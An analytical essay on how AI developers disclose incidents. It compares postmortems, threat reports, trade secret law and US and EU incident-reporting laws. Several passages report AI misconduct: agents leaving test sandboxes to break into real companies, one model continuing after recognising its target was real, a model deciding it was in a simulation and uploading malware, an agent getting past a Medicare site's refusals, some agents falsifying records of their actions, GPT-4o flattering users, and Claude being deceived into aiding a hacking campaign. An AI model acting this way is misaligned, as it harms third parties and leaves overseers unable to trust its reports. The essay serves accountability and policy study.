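A postmortem is a developer's published account of what went wrong, why, and what the developer changed in response. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and posted a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin", but was delighted with the fuller postmortem that OpenAI published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

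Later that year, bugs made some of Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers, occasionally with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English text. Anthropic explained the bugs in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). xAI's statements were much shorter. In May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

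The table compares these three accounts with Anthropic's disclosure of its break-ins and its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes how a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude for hacking.

| Account | Cause given | Training detail | Numbers affected | Delay | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-4o | Several changes that together encouraged flattery | Which kinds of reward changed, but not their weights | None | 7 days after the update was complete | None announced |
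| Anthropic on its bugs | Three faults in the systems that run Claude | None needed | Detailed percentages for one bug | 43 days after the first bug | None announced |
| xAI on Grok, May 2025 | An employee's unapproved change to the prompt | None | None reported | Under 2 days | Public could read later prompts |
| Anthropic on its break-ins | Test machines wrongly connected to the internet | Almost none | 3 organisations, 6 test runs | At least 3 months after the first, 6 days after discovery | Review by METR planned |
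| Anthropic on GTG-1002 | Attackers who deceived Claude | None | About 30 targets, a "handful" breached | About 2 months after detection | None in public |

OpenAI gave the most useful account of training. Its update had added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Another developer can use this lesson by testing for flattery before it launches a model trained on user feedback. It doesn't need to know how much weight OpenAI gave each reward, which OpenAI didn't publish. So a company can sometimes share a training lesson without revealing much to competitors, although this one revealed less than most because anyone who used ChatGPT could already see the thumbs buttons.

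OpenAI also admitted that some of its expert testers had felt the model was "slightly off". It launched the update anyway because automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. The disclosure is embarrassing, but it doesn't help anybody build a rival to ChatGPT, and other developers can learn from it not to dismiss testers' doubts.

Anthropic's postmortem on its bugs is the most technical of the five. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Another bug came from the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for Google's TPU chips. Under certain conditions, it could make Claude lose the word it should have ranked as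 most likely. Other companies use the same chips, so this disclosure resembles an airline's warning about a faulty part made by another company. Anthropic sent the compiler's engineers code that reproduced the fault.

Anthropic wrote in the postmortem that it does not "typically share this level of technical detail" about its infrastructure, but this time it had a commercial motive. Users had been complaining since early August, and by the time the postmortem appeared, Anthropic's reputation for reliability had "taken a notable hit", according to Willison. The postmortem let Anthropic deny that it ever reduces the quality of its models to cope with high demand, a practice that would have worried paying customers more than a bug.

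xAI was the quickest to explain itself, but it gave other developers little to learn from. An unauthorised change by an employee reveals nothing about how a company builds its model, so it is a cheap explanation to publish. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February 2025, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In May it admitted that somebody had got around its review process, and promised tighter checks and a round-the-clock monitoring team. It also put Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, on the website GitHub.

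Public prompts give outsiders only some of the information they need to understand a failure. In July 2025 Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed an instruction from Grok's prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that the changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content, and that companies first train such models on unfiltered online data. A reader of the prompt can't see that data or judge how strongly an instruction will affect the model.

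The account of the break-ins by Anthropic's models describes their behaviour openly but gives much less information about why the models behaved differently from each other. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the tests, left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their prompt that they had no access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target, and continued after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of code, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year as 2026. An unreleased research model broke into a third company and stopped when it realised the target was real.

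Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. This is the more comfortable conclusion for a developer, because it can close a network connection in an afternoon, whereas a model that keeps attacking a real company is a defective product. Anthropic published enough evidence for readers to disagree, but it did not explain what in the models' training might have made one stop and another continue. Other developers would need to know that to copy the better behaviour.

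### Why developers prefer to write about attackers

A threat intelligence report is a developer's published account of how malicious actors tried to use its models. Anthropic publishes them fairly regularly. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, lists reports from August 2025, November 2025 and September 2026, and tags the last with more than 30 groups or campaigns.

Reports of misuse by outsiders are easier to publish than postmortems because somebody else is to blame. A company that catches hackers can present itself as vigilant, and if the hackers achieved a lot with its model, readers also learn how capable the model is. In its GTG-1002 report, Anthropic described how it detected a hacking campaign, banned the accounts and notified victims over the following ten days. It said Claude had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, at speeds no human could match. It then argued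 that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence, and said its own investigators had relied on Claude extensively.

Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's paper on an AI cyberattack. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes one consultant's verdict, "90% Flex 10% Value". A threat report normally lists indicators of compromise, which are traces that defenders can look for in their own systems, such as the attackers' internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of their files. Anthropic published none and did not name the hacking tools involved. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had included such indicators in its report on another group thought to be linked to China and using AI.

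Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but complained that defenders still did not know where the model had failed, how often people had to intervene, or what AI had contributed beyond ordinary tools. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave CyberScoop some of these details for *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that people had built the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part of the operation, and that a person had to review Claude's list of targets before it could continue. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people. His account suggests that AI greatly increased the attackers' productivity, which is still alarming, but did not carry out the attack alone.

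Klein also said that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to publish them. Commercial secrecy is a poor explanation for this, because an attacker's internet address would not help OpenAI build a better model. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid alerting the attackers, or may have written the public report for a general audience. Some of the details Easterly wanted are more sensitive. The attackers' prompts, for example, would show other criminals how to deceive the model.

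The suspicion that the report was an advertisement is only partly fair. Anthropic volunteered that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work. An advertisement would probably have left this out, because it makes Claude look unreliable. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. But Meta published open models, so he also had a commercial interest in the argument.

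A more serious weakness is that Anthropic explained little about its own part in the failure. The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and divided the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. A postmortem would have examined which safeguards should have caught the attack, why they did not, and how long the attackers had been active before mid-September. Anthropic said only that the role-play had kept the attackers hidden long enough to launch their campaign, and that it had since improved its detection. Other developers need the missing details most, because the same deception may work on their models.

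### Why silence doesn't look like guilt

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that companies should end up disclosing everything even if no law requires it. Both versions were about sellers who know more than buyers about a product's quality.

Suppose customers know that five developers had zero, one, two, three and four serious incidents last year, but not which developer had how many. If all five stay silent, customers assume that each had the average, two. The developers with zero and one look worse than they are, so they publish their records. The average among the remaining three is then three, so the developer with two incidents publishes as well. That leaves an average of 3.5, and the developer with three publishes. Customers can then infer from the last developer's silence that it had four, so only that developer has nothing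 to gain by publishing.

The argument depends on several assumptions. Customers must be able to trust what a company publishes. Publishing must not harm the company, but it does if the report contains trade secrets. Most importantly, customers must know that the company has something to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies can hide bad news if outsiders are unsure whether there is any news.

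AI incidents fit Dye's version much better. Suppose customers think that one developer in ten has had a serious incident this year. A developer that has had none can't prove it, so it stays silent too. If a share h of the developers with an incident hide it, the chance that a silent developer is hiding one is

0.1h ÷ (0.1h + 0.9).

If every developer that has had an incident hides it, the chance that a silent developer is hiding one is 10%. Customers already believed this, so silence doesn't make them more suspicious. A developer that discloses an incident raises its own figure to 100%. Disclosure by competitors also makes silent developers look safer. If half of the developers with an incident disclose it, the chance that a silent one is hiding something falls to about 5%, and if nine in ten disclose, it falls to about 1%.

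Most of the detailed accounts that developers have published about their own mistakes concern failures they could no longer hide, because silence becomes much more damaging once outsiders know that something has happened. The researchers published their findings about DSEwiki on a Friday, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. OpenAI also confirmed an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after others had reported it. Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had seen those products misbehave before any of the companies explained why.

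Anthropic had reasons to disclose its break-ins even though no outsider had connected them with the company. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July had just made it seem more likely that other developers had similar incidents, so customers and officials would soon have started asking. Anthropic also had to warn the victims, any of which could have gone public, as Hugging Face did. And it compared fairly well with OpenAI. It listed four ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that it had found them through its own review and that its newest model had stopped. It also praised OpenAI for publishing and urged other developers to search their records, so a disclosure that served Anthropic's interests may also have helped the rest of the industry.

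### Three months in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. When the website refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the refusals. Australians heard about the break-in more than three months later.

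| Period in 2026 | Who knew | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to about 12 August | Nobody | 8 weeks |
| About 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI | 4 weeks |
| 10 to 24 September | OpenAI, then a growing number of Australian officials | 2 weeks |

According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found the break-in during a search of its old records that it began after the Hugging Face incident. The search covered billions of test and training runs, so the break-in probably went unnoticed for the first eight weeks because nobody had looked. The Australian government's systems also missed it.

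The next four weeks are harder to excuse. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported that OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts". Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting victims within three days of identifying its break-ins, although it had far fewer records to search. Services Australia, which runs the website, needed to know quickly because anyone else who found the flaw could have used it until the agency took the site offline on 15 September.

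Commercial secrecy doesn't explain the wait. The email OpenAI eventually sent, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, described how the model had made the server carry out instructions, which files it had read, and a small test file it had created there. OpenAI also wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. None of these details would help a competitor, and OpenAI could have sent a shorter warning in August.

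OpenAI sent the email at 2:42 a.m. Australian time to a public inbox for security tips. Staff checked the inbox once a day and did not see the message until the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it on the 19th. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted the company's procedures "were not up to scratch", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

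OpenAI published its framework and six reports the day after the Medicare site went offline, without mentioning the break-in. Under the framework, it aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Cases that affect a third party go on a slower track, which is sensible because an early announcement could expose a victim that is still checking its systems. Victims may also have their own reasons for wanting silence. On 18 September, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, and staff in the minister's office were wondering whether OpenAI would announce the break-in before the government did.

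Ministers described the impact as relatively minor, and most of the public anger was about OpenAI's delay of about 29 days. But organisations with no competitors can be slow too. An audit found that Services Australia reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

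## Whether sharing with peers or a consortium forfeits trade secret protection

A developer that describes a training failure to a competitor may reveal a trade secret. Under American law, it can still keep its rights to the secret, provided the competitor has accepted a duty to keep it confidential. If the developer publishes the secret or tells someone who owes no such duty, it can lose the protection permanently.

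### The legal test applied to an incident file

Under federal law (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3)), information is a trade secret only if it is actually secret, its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has economic value because it is secret. *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court that covers California), lists these three requirements.

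Information is actually secret if it is not generally known and people who could profit from it can't readily find it out by proper means. The computing budgets that OpenAI removed from the investigators' report probably meet this requirement, but the break-in at Hugging Face doesn't, because the victim announced it.

Reasonable measures are the precautions a sensible owner would take, such as limiting who can open the file, marking it confidential and having recipients sign a confidentiality agreement before it is sent. The law doesn't require perfect security. OpenAI's right to edit the investigators' report was a precaution of this kind.

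Much of what companies find embarrassing, such as how long staff ignored a warning, probably doesn't meet the requirement of economic value. A reward design is more likely to meet it, because a rival without access to it would have to develop its own.

A court would apply this test to each piece of information separately, so a developer can describe a flaw in a package service without giving up its rights in the training method. The U.S. Code (2021) also lists "compilations" as possible trade secrets. A full set of agents' transcripts could therefore be a trade secret even after the developer has published a few excerpts.

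### When a failure is a secret

Negative know-how, meaning knowledge of what failed, can be worth a lot of money to a rival. Suppose a developer spends $20m on three ways of training agents not to cheat, and two of them make the cheating worse. A rival that reads about the two failures can skip them and save most of that money.

The federal definition of a trade secret does not mention failures, but an account of a failed training method can qualify if it passes the same three-part test. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, is more explicit, giving the example of long and expensive research that proves a process will not work.

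A failure that any competent team would discover in an afternoon is readily ascertainable, so it can't be protected as a trade secret. Lawyers disagree about how far protection for knowledge of failures should go. Charles Tait Graves, a trade-secrets lawyer, argued in a 2007 critique that it works badly when applied to employees who change jobs, since they can hardly be expected to repeat their old employer's mistakes.

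The same difficulty affects incident sharing. "We tried this and it made things worse" may be the most useful sentence in a postmortem, but a recipient uses it by not trying the same thing. Both the developer that shared it and the recipient would struggle to prove whether the recipient had used it.

### What courts have decided about sharing

The Supreme Court stated the basic rule in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data a company had given to a regulator. An owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no obligation to keep it confidential loses the property right in it.

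Sharing a trade secret with business partners does not forfeit protection if the owner keeps control. Metallurgical Industries had modified a furnace to recover carbide from scrap metal, and had told another furnace maker and a European licensee about its changes. When it sued Fourtek over a similar furnace, the defendants argued that the changes were no longer secret. A federal appeals court disagreed in 1986, because the company had told only a limited group to further its own business. The court also doubted that knowledge of what works can be separated from knowledge of what fails, since an engineer who knows what to avoid can often work out what to do.

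Fail-Safe, a small company, was less careful when it worked with the motor manufacturer A. O. Smith on a pump that would stop swimming-pool drains from trapping people underwater. Fail-Safe signed agreements to protect A. O. Smith's information but never asked for one to protect its own. A. O. Smith later sold its own safety motors. Fail-Safe sued and lost in 2012 because it had not taken reasonable precautions. Engineers who share safety information in a spirit of cooperation could easily make the same mistake.

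Even a signed agreement protects only the information it covers. Convolve showed its hard-drive technology to Seagate and Compaq under an agreement that treated information from a meeting as confidential only if Convolve confirmed this in writing afterward. A federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that Convolve had lost trade secret protection for the information it failed to confirm. Developers dealing with an incident will often talk on hurried calls, so an agreement between them should protect spoken information without requiring written confirmation.

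The closest case to a large industry exchange concerns the DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the system for scrambling films on DVDs to hundreds of companies under confidentiality terms. Despite this wide sharing, a California judge thought in 2000 that the system was probably a trade secret, and ordered people to stop posting a program that defeated it. In 2004 an appeals court ruled that the association had probably lost its secret by the time it asked for the order, apparently because strangers had already spread copies of the program across the internet, not because of the licensing.

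Most of these decisions applied state law, which uses much the same test as the federal statute. None concerned competitors telling each other about their own failures. Disputes over what companies reveal to standards bodies offer little guidance because they have mostly been about patents. A court might infer a duty of confidence from the way an AI incident exchange works, but a developer would be unwise to depend on that.

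### One file sent to three places

Suppose a developer's incident file describes a flaw in a shared package service, the reward that led its agents to cheat, and two training fixes that failed. Only the reward and the failed fixes are trade secrets. The developer sends the file to one peer under a confidentiality agreement, to a six-company consortium to which it belongs, and to an exchange with more than 120 members that publishes after 30 days. The table assesses each disclosure as if it were the only one.

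| Recipient | Legal protection for the training details | Commercial advantage left |
|---|---|---|
| One peer | Intact while the peer is bound and keeps its word | Intact against everyone else |
| Consortium of six | Intact if all five recipients are bound | Much reduced against those five, intact against outsiders |
| Exchange, before publication | Probably intact if everyone with access is bound, but easier to challenge | Reduced against every member that can use it |
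| Exchange, after publication | Lost for whatever it publishes, intact for what it leaves out | None for the published details |

When a developer shares an incident report with one peer, the main legal risk lies in the terms of the confidentiality agreement. If the agreement lasts only three years, a court may decide that trade secret protection ended with it. The developer can sue a peer that leaks the report, but if the contents spread widely, it will probably receive damages and not regain trade secret protection.

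In the consortium, the developer can keep its legal rights and still lose most of their value. If five leading competitors know how the reward went wrong, the developer has no lead over them on that point, though it can still stop a seventh company from using a stolen copy. Limits on use preserve some of the advantage. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, which also has six members, lets recipients use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes.

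The DVD case suggests that the exchange could have 120 members without destroying the secret. But a judge might ask why a reasonable owner would send its training details to 120 organisations when most of them do not train models. Leaks also become more likely as recipients are added. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is 1% with one recipient, about 5% with five and about 70% with 120.

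Unlike sharing within the consortium, publication by the exchange permanently allows anyone to use the information, including companies that have never shared anything. SAFE's draft rules appear to let members avoid this. Axios reports that members would publish a preliminary report within 30 days only "when appropriate", and Channel Dive reports that publication would be subject to security and legal limits.

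The developer in this example should therefore write two documents. It can send the account of the package flaw to all 120 members and let the exchange publish it as soon as a fix is ready. It should put the training details in a separate annex for the peer or the consortium, whose members are also the companies most likely to need them.

### The risk of reading a rival's file

A company that receives an incident report also takes a legal risk. Under federal law, a company can misappropriate a secret it obtained honestly if it uses it without consent while knowing it had a duty to limit that use. Developing the same idea independently is lawful, but a company that changes its own training two months after reading a rival's report may have to convince a jury that the two were unrelated.

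In the 1990s, a small company called Celeritas showed Rockwell, which made modem chips, a way to send data over mobile phone networks, under a confidentiality agreement. Rockwell then began its own project using the same technology and assigned engineers to it who had seen Celeritas's work. A jury awarded more than $57m, and in 1998 an appeals court upheld the finding that Rockwell had broken the agreement.

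Companies use three kinds of contract term to manage this risk:

- **Limits on use** state what the recipient may do with the file. A term such as "safety purposes only" works well for a software flaw. It works less well for training, where safety and product quality overlap.
- **Separate teams** keep the file away from people building competing products. A few reviewers read it and pass on only a cleared instruction, such as "check whether any of our tasks are impossible". The drawback is that the engineers who would fix a training problem are usually the ones building the next model, so the people who most need the details may not get them.
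- **Residuals clauses** let the recipient use whatever its staff remember without consulting the file. They reassure the recipient, but the developer that shared the file may be giving away nearly everything, since anyone can remember a one-sentence training lesson.

A residuals clause usually refers to human memory, but staff at an AI company might well paste a shared incident report into an AI assistant, and the text might later be used to train another model. An agreement between developers should expressly forbid this, because it would be very hard to show afterwards what the model had learned from the report.

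A lawsuit between two AI developers shows why companies worry, and why some of that worry may be excessive. Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI staff to obtain trade secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI* reports that a judge had already found xAI likely to succeed against one of its former engineers, Xuechen Li. But Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself.

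xAI revised its complaint and lost again on 15 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that it had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate secrets. Lin also held that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She did not allow xAI to amend its complaint again.

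The ruling is less reassuring for a company that joins an incident exchange. xAI lost largely because it could not connect OpenAI itself to the information. An exchange keeps records of who received which file and when, so a developer suing another member could easily prove that the member received the information and would have to argue only about whether the member used it.

Proving use would still be difficult. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* asks how anyone could show, especially before seeing the other side's documents, that a specific file or method had shaped a frontier model. The accuser has to prove its case, so this difficulty favours the recipient in court, but the recipient could still have to pay for a lawsuit and let a rival's lawyers search its training records.

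### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Congress dealt with similar fears about computer security in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with the government. Indicators include descriptions of security flaws, methods of exploiting them, and the harm caused by an attack. Defensive measures are techniques for detecting or stopping attacks.

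The Act provides that a company does not waive trade secret protection by giving this information to the federal government, but it has no matching clause for sharing with competitors. It does require private recipients to obey any lawful limits that the sender places on the information, such as a confidentiality condition. A developer that attaches no such condition has to rely on ordinary trade-secret law.

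The Act also protects companies from lawsuits over sharing or receiving qualifying information. This would help a company sued merely for accepting a rival's report of a security flaw, but probably not one that then built the rival's method into a product.

Much AI incident data falls outside the Act, because the information has to describe a threat to the security of computer systems or data, or a defence against one:

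- The flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in the package service almost certainly qualify, and so does the way the agents entered Hugging Face.
- The rewards that encouraged the behaviour probably do not, because another company can recognise and block the attack without knowing about them.
- A chatbot that flatters users or invents financial data threatens no computer system, so neither the incident nor its cause would normally qualify.
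- A prompt that tricks a model into helping with a biological weapon is a harder case, but it probably falls outside unless it also defeats a control that protects a computer system or its data.

The Act therefore covers the security lessons that developers are already fairly willing to share, but not most of the training lessons that they are reluctant to share.

Companies also can't be sure that the Act will last. It expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that autumn, let it lapse again at the end of January, and then renewed it in February until September 2026. The February renewal applied retroactively to the original expiry date (Brown 2026, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). Sharing stays legal during a lapse, but companies can no longer rely on the Act's protections (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allowed to sunset*). A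 company deciding whether to share during a lapse can't know whether Congress will later renew the Act retroactively.

The Act was in force only until December 11, 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend its liability protections to 2035. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who wants a renewal to address his concerns about free speech, according to *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (Federal News Network, 2026). Industry groups also warned that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and repair security flaws in the age of AI.

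### The European rule

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 uses nearly the same three-part test for a trade secret as American law. It also allows independent discovery and makes a recipient liable for using a secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement. A developer that shares an incident file with European peers therefore needs much the same contract as it would under American law.

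The Directive differs by protecting people who reveal a trade secret to expose misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, if they act to protect the general public interest. An employee who discloses that a developer has concealed a dangerous incident might have this defence. The defence would not normally cover a competitor that uses the same information to improve its own model.

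## What reporting laws demand and what they let developers withhold

Confidentiality agreements protect developers that choose to share incidents. Reporting laws make sharing mandatory, but the American laws passed so far require developers to disclose very little, and only to government officials.

### Four laws compared

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois adopted SB 315 in July. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same words, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as using the same core template.

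The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". A voluntary code of practice sets out the details, and the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that the reporting duty began in August 2025 and that the Commission could enforce it from August 2026.

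| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same | The same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
| Deadline | 15 days after "discovering" it | 72 hours after a determination or "reasonable belief" | 72 hours after "reasonable belief" | "Without undue delay". The code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
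| Content | Date, why it qualifies, "a short and plain statement", and whether it involved internal use | The same | The same | Under the code, the chain of events, root cause and response |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
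| Trade secrets | Officials "shall strongly consider" the risk before passing a report on | Officials "may consider" it | Officials "shall strongly consider" it | Officials must keep them confidential |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

All three states also require a developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the shortest deadline in the European code is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, but that duty does not apply yet.

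The starting point of the deadline can matter as much as its length. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't postpone the report by prolonging its investigation. California's period begins with "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when it started. After OpenAI found the Medicare break-in, it spent about four weeks checking the facts before it told anyone, which would have been too long under any of these laws, had they covered the incident.

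The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. OpenAI's annualised revenue is $50bn, so it takes in $1m about every ten minutes. A developer that wants to stay silent would worry more about the scandal if someone found out than about the fine.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets developers redact trade secrets, but only from documents they publish, such as their safety frameworks. A developer that redacts a document must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law gives no similar right to redact incident reports, but a developer hardly needs one, because a short and plain statement of the incident need not mention training.

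### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

The break-in clearly doesn't fit three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the categories for stolen model weights and loss of control, and the damage was far below the threshold for catastrophic harm. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena compared the break-in with each part of that category's definition.

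The model must first have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought it was arguable whether the agents had done this. The agents had bypassed their restrictions and looked for stolen answers, but they might have been using every available means to finish the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The case that they had used deception became stronger in August, when the outside investigators reported that some agents had falsified records of their actions.

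The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to see whether the models would deceive it or attack a real company, so the break-in probably meets this condition.

Finally, the behaviour must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest part to satisfy. A competent lawyer could argue either side. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, and while Arnold and Llerena accept that autonomous hacking makes a disaster more likely, most improvements in AI do too. However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both.

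Arnold and Llerena conclude that the duty to report was unclear. They object that, under the definition, a developer can't tell whether it must report until it knows whether its model deceived it and how dangerous that was, and finding out may take a full investigation. They would require reports of events likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, and would include model theft and loss of control even if nobody was harmed.

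If the Californian duty did apply, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report, because it connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. The report could have consisted of the date, a sentence on why the incident qualified, a note that the models were in internal use, and a statement that AI agents had escaped a test environment and entered another company's systems. OpenAI had already told the public more than that on 21 July.

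The European reporting duty looks easier to trigger. The code, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. But most of the agents ran on the research prototype, which OpenAI never put on the market, and the AI Act's duties may not apply to such a model. The Commission would also have to decide whether the harm to Hugging Face was serious enough.

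### What happens to a secret once a government holds it

A developer that gives a secret to a government depends on that government's promises of confidentiality. Monsanto had sent American regulators health and safety data about its pesticides. In 1978 Congress allowed the regulator to publish some of this data and to use it when assessing competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret is property, so the government may have to pay for taking it. But Monsanto could claim compensation only for data it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, because it knew the new terms when it submitted data after that. The court also refused to stop the disclosure, so Monsanto could seek only money.

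An AI developer that files a report in California also knows that officials may share it with other parts of government, so the developer would have little ground for complaint if they did. But a state can't take whatever it likes just by announcing its terms in advance. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients.

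New York and Illinois, like California, exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so a developer doesn't have to prove that anything in them is secret. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* extends the exemption to reports that officials pass to other government bodies. But state exemptions don't bind federal agencies, so if California sent a report to one, the federal Freedom of Information Act would determine whether a newspaper or a competitor could obtain it.

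That act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, many courts treated information that companies had to submit as confidential mainly if releasing it was likely to cause them substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), in which a grocers' trade association fought a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each shop in the country received in food stamps. Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

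The change helps a developer protect its reputation as well as its secrets. The date staff noticed a warning is no use to a rival, so an agency might have had to release it under the old test. A developer can now argue that it always keeps such dates private. It would still have to show that a date in an incident log counts as commercial information, and a court might disagree.

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's secrets without legal authority can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year and dismissed. The act doesn't cover state employees, including those who receive reports under SB 53.

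Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, everyone who applies the law must protect trade secrets. Authorities may request only the information they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it, but they can still issue warnings. Article 78(5) lets them share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision because European regulators may soon know more than the US government about incidents at American companies.

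### A report that no other developer reads

Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report incidents, and the experience of airlines supports this. But when the law already requires a report, confidentiality can help only by making it more candid. The state laws provide a good deal of confidentiality but require almost no candour, so the reports they cover contain very little that needs protection.

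The laws also give other developers no way to read incident reports. California and Illinois list the bodies that may receive a report, and New York allows its office to send reports to "other governmental entities". None of these provisions mentions other AI companies.

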